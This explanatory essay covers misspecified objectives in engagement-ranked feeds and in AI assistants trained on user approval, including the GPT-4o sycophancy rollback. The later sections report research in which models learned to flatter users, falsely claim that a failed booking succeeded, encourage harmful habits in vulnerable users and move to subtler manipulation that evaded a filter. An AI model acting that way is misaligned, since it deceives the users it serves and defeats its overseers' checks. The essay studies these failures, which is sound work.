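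The model fits the finding that users preferred the political posts in a chronological feed to those Twitter's ranker chose. It also suggests that the number of visits should track users' benefit more closely than time spent does, because the reflective part of the user decides whether to open the app. That partly justifies Facebook's attention to sessions. But a visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, not how much, and people also open apps out of habit, which the model does not allow for.

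A company that solved this problem completely could still do great damage. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a person's reflective preferences as the real ones, and many of Milli's participants wanted to see attacks on their opponents even on reflection. The model also counts only the user's own benefit, so by its standard a feed that supplies a rumor about Muslims serves a user well if that user values the rumor on reflection.

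### People whom the objective leaves out

Suppose that two posts compete for the top place in a feed. One is a false rumor about a shopkeeper. It is worth 3 to its readers, who think it warns them of a danger, and does 5 units of harm to the shopkeeper and his family. The other is a correction, which is worth 2 to its readers and harms nobody. Even if the platform measures the value to readers perfectly, it ranks the rumor first. It could instead subtract harm to others, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

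$$\text{score} = \text{value to readers} - \lambda \times \text{harm to others}$$

The rumor then scores $3 - 5\lambda$ and the correction still scores 2, so the correction ranks first once $\lambda$ is above 0.2, meaning the platform gives the shopkeeper more than a fifth of the weight it gives its readers. At equal weight the rumor scores −2, and showing nothing would be better than showing it.

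Measuring the harm is the hard part, because the shopkeeper's clicks do not reveal it and he may not have an account. If the platform's software detects only a tenth of the harm, and so estimates it at 0.5, the rumor scores 2.5 at equal weight and still ranks first. The weight on harm would have to exceed 2 for the correction to rank first. Facebook had a similar problem in at-risk countries, where its classifier missed much of the relevant content.

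Harm is also not always a reason to demote a post. An accurate report that a minister took bribes harms the minister, and the formula would lower the report's score because of that harm. Somebody has to decide which harms should count, and no amount of data on users' behavior can settle that question.

People also fail to consider third parties when no ranker is involved, as people in India did when they forwarded kidnapping rumors. But an engagement ranker learns from such choices and can repeat them on a much larger scale.

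This explanation fits the attacks on minorities best of the four, because most of the victims were not among the people whose reactions the ranker was predicting. It identifies what the objective lacked, but not how many attacks a better objective would have prevented.

### When an incomplete objective becomes costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that omit things people care about. In one example, the designers of a content feed care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. The total value is the sum of all four. Their squares cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space.

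Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chronological feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the ranker raises the first two, the others fall, and the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5. Nothing in the objective stops the ranker there. If no value can fall below zero, it ends with the first two at about 7.1 and the others at 0. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, although the ranker's own score has risen throughout. A company that tested the ranker only during the early improvement would conclude that it worked.

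The theorem is stronger than this example. Under its assumptions, the total eventually falls below any level one cares to name. These assumptions hold for feeds to different degrees:

| Assumption | Does it hold for feeds? |
|---|---|
| The objective omits something that people value | Yes, including the safety of people who are not users |
| Something omitted can get extremely bad before it reaches a floor | Yes, since people can be killed |
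| Pushing far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad overall | Probably, since more engagement is worth less and less |
| Giving up some of one good always makes room for more of another | Only partly |
| The system pushes its score as high as it can go | Only partly, since a ranker can choose only among existing posts |
| The objective never changes | No, since companies often revise their weights |

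The theorem's most important assumption is that a system can always gain engagement by sacrificing community well-being. In a real feed, this is true only where harmful posts draw more reactions than the posts that would replace them. Facebook found a way to demote some posts that users considered bad for the world without reducing sessions, so at least some of the harm did not increase sessions. The theorem is therefore a good reason to worry about what a feed's objective omits, but it doesn't prove that engagement ranking must ruin a society.

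Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies. One is to prevent the system from affecting anything the objective omits, which is difficult when nobody can list everything it omits. Facebook's demotion of deep reshares was a crude attempt in this direction, because it limited how far any post could spread, so Facebook didn't have to identify the harmful ones first.

The other remedy is to keep revising the objective to include whatever currently matters most. This works if the system sacrifices omitted goods only when it gains something by doing so, and if it changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Facebook took about three years to remove the extra weight on angry reactions, while the mob reached the mosque in Southport within about 32 hours. Revision can correct a gradual decline in the quality of a feed, but it is too slow to prevent a riot. Revision also requires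 the people in charge to look at what the objective omits, whereas Facebook judged some revisions by their effect on MSI.

### Rankers that change their users

A system that predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second possibility. The system might change users' interests or drive some users away. For example, if inflammatory posts repel moderates and attract extremists, the audience becomes more uniform and predictions improve, even though nobody has changed their mind.

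Whether a system learns to exploit this depends on how its designers train it. If they reward a ranker only for predicting the next click, it gets no credit for changes in users that help it later. The incentive exists, but this training hides it from the ranker. Krueger and colleagues found that adding a second layer of selection can reveal it. In a simulated news service, they trained 20 rankers in parallel and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. With this selection, users' interests and the mix of users changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The effect appeared only among rankers that were more than 60% accurate.

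In that simulation, showing people an article always increased their interest in its topic, so some change was inevitable, but selection accelerated it. The researchers also tried moving rankers between separate groups of users, so that no ranker could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in simpler tests but not in the simulated news service.

Social media companies also select among rankers by testing versions on users and keeping the ones that produce more sessions. Such a test could favor a version partly because it made people's habits more rigid, without anyone intending this. No evidence establishes that this has happened.

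Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a ranker that maximizes immediate engagement with one that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximize engagement over a sequence of choices. They gave their simulated users tastes that could change, and made users with certain tastes choose less randomly. The long-term ranker pushed users strongly toward one of these predictable tastes, and the short-term ranker pushed them the same way, but much less.

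| Ranker | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The penalty applied when users' tastes moved away from where they started, or from where they would have gone under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight. It was 8% compared with the short-term ranker but 30% compared with the long-term one, which would matter to a company already using the long-term ranker. They deliberately built a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

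### Feedback without changed minds

A ranker can also distort what it measures without changing anyone's views. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) presents a model in which each news item lies at some distance from the truth and each user has a fixed opinion. An item gets one point for a click and $\eta$ more if the user likes or shares it. Items with more points rank higher, and users are more likely to click on items near the top. Users with extreme opinions are the most likely to like and share.

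In a simulation, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. It also increased a measure of the gap between what the two political sides read from 1.8 to 2.8. The supply of news was balanced throughout. Both measures rose because the minority who reacted most had more influence over what everybody saw.

This result depends on extreme users reacting more than others. If they like and share no more than other users do, raising $\eta$ reduces both misinformation and polarization while still increasing engagement. Germano and colleagues cite research by Bakshy and others on more than 10 million American Facebook users. It found that users at the ideological extremes did a disproportionate amount of the sharing of political and other serious news, but not of sport and entertainment. The same objective could therefore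 be harmless for recipes but damaging for politics, which supports Facebook's later decision to reduce the weight on comments and shares for political posts only.

The researchers also compared surveys from before and after Facebook's switch to MSI, which in effect raised $\eta$. In Italy and the United States, people who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, became more extreme and more hostile to the other side relative to people who did not. This fits the model, but both countries held national elections in 2018, and people who follow politics online might have responded more strongly to the campaigns even without the switch.

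The surveys also seem to conflict with Meta's 2020 experiments, which found no effect on polarization. Germano and colleagues, like Bak-Coleman and colleagues, suggest that such experiments miss the effects of changing everyone's feed. This could reconcile the results, but it does not confirm the survey findings.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worked with Carroll on the simulations of changing tastes, has made the boldest claim of this kind. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he argued that a system maximizes clicks by sending each person a sequence of posts that gradually makes them "more susceptible to clicking" on whatever comes next, rather than by sending what already interests them. Each nudge is small, but people receive hundreds a day. Russell has also argued that people with extreme political views are more predictable,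 so radicalizing people would help the system maximize clicks.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) found in simulations that a system trained for long-term engagement can learn to shift users' preferences, and Carroll and colleagues later found the same. The 2023 experiment on X provides some evidence from real users. People who switched to the ranked feed began following activists whom the ranker had shown them, and some of their political opinions changed. A ranker can therefore influence what its users will want to see later, but the experiment did not test whether their clicks became easier to predict.

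There are good reasons to doubt that today's feeds cause harm by changing users to make them more predictable. The formulas X has published add up predicted reactions to one post at a time, and nothing in them is aimed at changing a user over weeks. Changing someone's tastes is also a slow and uncertain way to gain clicks, while matching posts to existing tastes gains them immediately. The link between extremism and predictability is an assumption. In Twitter's own audit, parties of the far left and far right generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties did, which one would not expect from a system that had learned to radicalize people.

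The first of these objections may weaken with time. Carroll and colleagues describe training for long-term engagement as a growing trend and cite work by YouTube and Meta.

Russell said in the podcast that the relevant facts were hidden inside the companies, that the data available outside them were suggestive but not conclusive, and that his claim about manipulation rested on mathematical models. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also notes that almost all popular platforms keep their rankers secret. The question would be difficult even with the companies' data. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains that when a system keeps retraining, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

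A company could test Russell's claim by randomly assigning new users to an engagement-ranked feed or a chronological one for a year. It could then show both groups the same posts and train a separate model, on equal amounts of data, to predict each group's clicks. If the group with the ranked feed were more predictable, that would support the claim. The company would also have to track people who left, because a ranker that drives away unpredictable users would produce the same result as one that changes people. Until somebody runs such a test, the claim is a reasonable warning about systems that plan ahead, but it remains unproven for existing feeds.

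### Whose objective it should be

Russell gave the companies some benefit of the doubt and called polarization a by-product, but he also said that an algorithm's profits create pressure not to change it. A harsher critic could say that nothing was misspecified. On this view, Facebook wanted to hold people's attention and sell ads, its ranker did that, and the harm fell on others. Facebook's choice of the weaker demotion for posts that were "bad for the world" supports this view.

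But the objective also failed the company in some ways. By early 2019, MSI no longer helped increase sessions, and the 2018 test without ranking suggests engagement was an imperfect proxy for revenue as well as for users' wishes. Fixing these problems would make a feed more profitable, but any protection for people who don't use it would be incidental.

Theory does not settle whose interests should count. For Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the person or body a system serves can be a user, a designer or a company. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls a system misaligned if its objective differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans", but does not specify who is relevant. Facebook's feed in 2017 may have been fairly well aligned if only the company's shareholders are relevant, but it was badly misaligned if the Rohingya are too.

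Economists call harm that a business imposes on others an externality, and often recommend taxing it. Germano and colleagues propose a tax on each like or share, which would give platforms a reason to put less weight on them. The government would not have to judge individual posts or dictate a formula, and it could tax political content more heavily than entertainment. But the proposal relies on the model's assumption that extreme users react the most. Where they don't, putting less weight on likes and shares would increase misinformation. A flat tax would also apply equally to sharing an appeal for flood volunteers and sharing the rumor about the shopkeeper.

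A weight on harm to others would address the shopkeeper's problem more directly, but someone would have to set it. A company has little financial reason to set it high, because the victims may be neither its users nor its advertisers' customers. Lawmakers could require a weight, but that would help only if they cared about the victims. In 2017, Myanmar's army or its civilian government would probably have set the weight on harm to the Rohingya at zero.

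## AI assistants trained on user approval, and how to specify objectives for large populations

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes its own replies instead of choosing among other people's posts, but its objective can have the same faults as a feed's. Companies train assistants partly on what people approve of, which is only a proxy for what helps them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model using a new training signal based on user approval, and had to withdraw the update within days.

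### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models. After learning from examples of ideal responses, a model goes through reinforcement learning. It writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Their relative weights shape the model's behavior, much as the weights on predicted likes and replies shape a feed.

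The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but it can also favor agreeable replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, including better use of the model's memory of past chats, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

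Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users score the frank reply at 0.6 and the flattering one at 0.9. If the user ratings count half as much as the primary signal, the frank reply scores higher overall, 1.1 to 0.95. If they count one and a half times as much, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.85 to 1.7. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

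The updated model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of the truth or their own interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a harmful reply to a prompt about an eating disorder as an example. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

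OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could tell from early use that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy. A small number of users then tried the new version in an A/B test, which compared it with the old one, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

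One of the measures in these A/B tests was the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which had just become part of the reward. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not it has become more useful. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged changes to its feed by their effect on MSI.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would block a launch over a model's behavior even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase in which users could give feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental-health tests in which simulated users pressure the model.

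### Sycophancy in 2026

Recent models do very well on simple tests of sycophancy, such as a single question with a false premise. In one small set of such tests, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 results, and took this as a sign that the tests had become too easy.

Models do much worse in longer conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user put pressure on eight current models over five messages, such as by insisting without new evidence or mentioning their own distress. The models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of 390 scenarios. Almost all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that had made a test model fail, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

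An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model but made most of them colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, but in a separate set of scenarios, its rate of failing to acknowledge what users had said about their feelings or circumstances rose from 5.5% to 42%. With a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth, the two rates were 25% and about 1%. The researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

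Progress between model generations is also uneven. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored Gemini models on 350 prompts designed to provoke sycophancy. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview averaged 1.42. The generation between them did worse.

None of these tests shows how much of the sycophancy comes from training on approval. Models also learn from text in which people flatter each other, and Pulipaka and colleagues cite work in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic. To isolate the effect of approval, researchers have to train a model on it and compare that model with the version from before the training.

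### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose makers had already trained it to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. The researchers converted the best and worst ratings into thumbs-up and thumbs-down, retrained the model on them, and repeated the process.

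Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users used the model as a therapist and wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage the habit.

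Realistically, not every user would reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in these users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of the users' character made them easier to identify, but the researchers report that the result did not depend on such descriptions.

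This would be hard to detect in an ordinary trial. Among 10,000 users, 200 would get harmful advice, and their thumbs-up would slightly raise the average rating. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it either. In the version where 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data to the training improved scores on these tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting.

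Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. It shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such weaknesses if they exist, but not how many real users have them or how strongly those users would reward bad advice. The researchers argue that even a small minority of such users would be enough for a model to learn this behavior. They found similar behavior in other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. When they tried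 to train for approval over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much further, though better methods might change that.

### Training to win customers, votes and attention

People other than an assistant's maker can also train a model on approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in the version discussed below, on the audience's comments too.

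For sales and elections, the paper's abstract combines gains and harms from different models or training methods. This table groups the results by model, using the training method that included comments.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original model | Type of deception | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
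| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception became more common in five of the six cases, although the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. The study's best-known figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts won more often while containing less disinformation, so greater success did not require more deception.

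El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by traits such as age and income instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language again became more common. Election disinformation did not change on average, and posts that encouraged harmful behavior became slightly rarer. So part of the result depends on how the researchers described the audience.

The researchers also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and 56.2% preferred the trained model's version, almost exactly the simulated result. This is good evidence that simulated audiences can predict which pitch appeals to people at first sight, but it doesn't test what happens afterward. One trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone. The simulated customers never received a watch, but a real buyer who got one with a different case could return it and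 leave a bad review. The researchers acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims, which would weaken the incentive to make them.

### Feeds and assistants compared

A feed can show the same post to millions of people within hours. Readers can also see that others have liked or shared it, so someone who is angry about a rumor can expect others to join him if he acts on it. An assistant replies privately and doesn't show how many others have received the same advice, so on its own it is much less likely to gather a crowd outside, say, a mosque.

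An AI assistant's harmful effects could be spread very widely. If people had 100 million conversations a day with one assistant, and in one of every 10,000 it encouraged a user to confront a neighbor about an imagined offense, it would give that bad advice 10,000 times a day across thousands of towns. The police in any one town would see nothing unusual. Outside researchers could not count these conversations as they counted views of the Southport rumor, because the conversations are private.

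The two systems also differ in how far training can push them. A ranker can only promote lies that somebody has already written, but an assistant can write one for each user. An assistant is therefore closer to the system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which raises its score as far as possible. But an assistant's maker can correct it in every conversation at once. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions in a night, while changing what publishers and politicians write for a feed takes months or years.

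Assistants and recommenders can also reinforce each other. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* wrote social media posts, and a recommender could spread the made-up claims in those posts to people who had never used the models.

### Small nudges over eight weeks

If an assistant repeats the same tendency in many conversations, its total effect depends on how much each conversation changes people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured this for political opinions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on a certain economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

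Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Open persuasion has also worked in other studies. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the petition-signing rate by 19.7 points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after one conversation.

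But a chatbot can't argue openly with users unless they agree to it. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments assigning people to such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in real campaigns.

The covert result is a useful guide to the most that occasional hints are likely to shift an average person's view of one policy. A one-point shift could still matter in a close vote, since it would amount to 100,000 out of 10 million users if the chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction. In the experiment, the chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, so the effects on a real population would largely have cancelled out.

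The study is much less informative about sycophancy, because a sycophantic assistant agrees with users instead of arguing against them. It may be easier to strengthen someone's existing suspicion of his neighbors than to change his mind. The study also could not measure harm to a small vulnerable minority, because 2% of one group would be about 21 people if the three groups were equal in size.

### Measures that do not enter the reward

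Companies and researchers have suggested several ways to choose better objectives for systems with very many users. Most address one fault and leave others in place.

To keep its promise to value long-term satisfaction, OpenAI needs a way to measure it. One method is a long-run holdout, in which a random group of users stays on an older version for months. Twitter did this when it kept 1% of its users on the chronological feed. The company can then compare the holdout with other users long after the novelty of an update has faded. However, people in the holdout miss improvements, and the results arrive late. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a year-long comparison would have measured only their combined effect.

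Using the results as a reward is also dangerous. Like the long-term ranker in Carroll and colleagues' simulations, an assistant rewarded for satisfaction after six months would have an incentive to change its users, by making them easier to satisfy or more dependent on it. It is safer to use long-term satisfaction to evaluate a model than to train it.

Pulipaka and colleagues make the same argument about their own test. They released it for evaluation only, because a model trained on its scores would learn to please the automated judge instead of becoming less sycophantic. A company that follows this advice gives up training data that might have helped. It may also find it hard to keep the test separate from training. If staff train 20 versions of a model and launch the one with the best score, they have optimized for the test without putting it in the reward. Krueger and colleagues used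 a simulated news service to show how such selection can bring out behavior that training did not reward. Using the test only to pass or fail a model, and replacing its scenarios regularly, would reduce this problem.

### Limits that approval cannot outweigh

In a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for any fault. A hard limit removes this trade by excluding some replies before the comparison begins:

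$$\text{maximize } \sum_k w_k \, r_k(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \le c$$

Here $r_k(x)$ is the score that signal $k$ gives to reply $x$, $w_k$ is the signal's weight, $h(x)$ is an estimate of the reply's harm or falsehood, and $c$ is the highest value of $h(x)$ the company will accept. In the invented GPT-4o example, the flattering reply scored highest once the thumbs ratings had more weight than the primary signal. If the reply contained a falsehood that put $h(x)$ above $c$, it would be rejected whatever the weights.

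OpenAI's commitment to block launches over a model's behavior applies such a limit to whole models. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a limit on what a model says. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, models told to argue for a conspiracy theory substantially increased belief in it. Also instructing the models to provide only accurate information dramatically reduced that effect.

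A limit can make an assistant less helpful. Pulipaka's accuracy prompt made models colder, and a strict limit will also exclude some harmless replies. A more serious objection comes from Williams and colleagues, whose filter was a limit of this kind on the training data. In the booking setting, the model moved to a subtler form of manipulation that stayed just within the limit. A limit is only as good as the estimate $h(x)$, and training will push the model toward replies where that estimate is wrong.

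Companies could also tighten their limits temporarily, as Facebook did with its emergency settings in 2020. In the hours after an attack, an assistant might refuse to name a suspect the police had not named. It would withhold some true information, and someone at the company would have to decide when the emergency began and ended.

### People outside the conversation

El and Zou want incentives that make companies bear the social costs of their models. The objective would then include harm to non-users, but sales or engagement would fall wherever deception had raised them. This harm would be at least as hard to measure as the harm from a feed, because an assistant has only the user's side of the story. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a manager who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. The manager's thumbs-up would not reflect any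 harm to the colleague, but a simple penalty for that harm could also make the assistant refuse to help with a justified complaint.

Their scoring rules offer a partial solution. A reply fails if it assigns more blame or recommends stronger action than the evidence justifies. The assistant can therefore help write a factual complaint, but not one that accuses the colleague of malice. This gives absent people some protection without requiring an estimate of how much harm they would suffer. It would not protect people endangered by an accurate document, such as refugees whose addresses appear in a list.

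Many harms become visible only across large numbers of conversations. OpenAI found the fault in GPT-4o partly by watching how people used it after launch, and wrote that real-world use helps it find problems that its tests miss. A company could go further and regularly check samples of conversations for what its assistant tends to encourage, in which groups of users and about whom. This would reduce privacy, because a person or a system would have to read conversations that users thought were private. Averages would also miss the most vulnerable users, which is why Williams and colleagues warn against relying on population-level scores and suggest inspecting individual conversations that look suspicious. The risk assessments that European law requires of the largest platforms could overlook these users too if they relied on averages.

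### Who chooses the objective

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that one default personality could not suit 500 million people. It proposed letting users adjust the assistant and looking for ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the assistant's default behavior.

Personal settings are easy to offer and respect differences in taste, but they don't protect users from their own worst choices. The users who rewarded bad advice in the simulated therapy sessions would presumably have chosen an assistant that gave it. Personal settings also don't protect other people, such as a neighbor or colleague the user is angry with.

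A public process could consider the people whom user ratings leave out. Citizens could debate, for example, how readily an assistant should challenge a user who accuses somebody else, and a company could write the answer into its rules. This would be slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company would have to accept answers that drove users away. It would also have to decide who takes part. A vote limited to users would leave out the same people as the ratings do. If a whole country votes, a majority can still choose rules that endanger a minority it dislikes, so some of the hard limits would have to be exempt from the vote.
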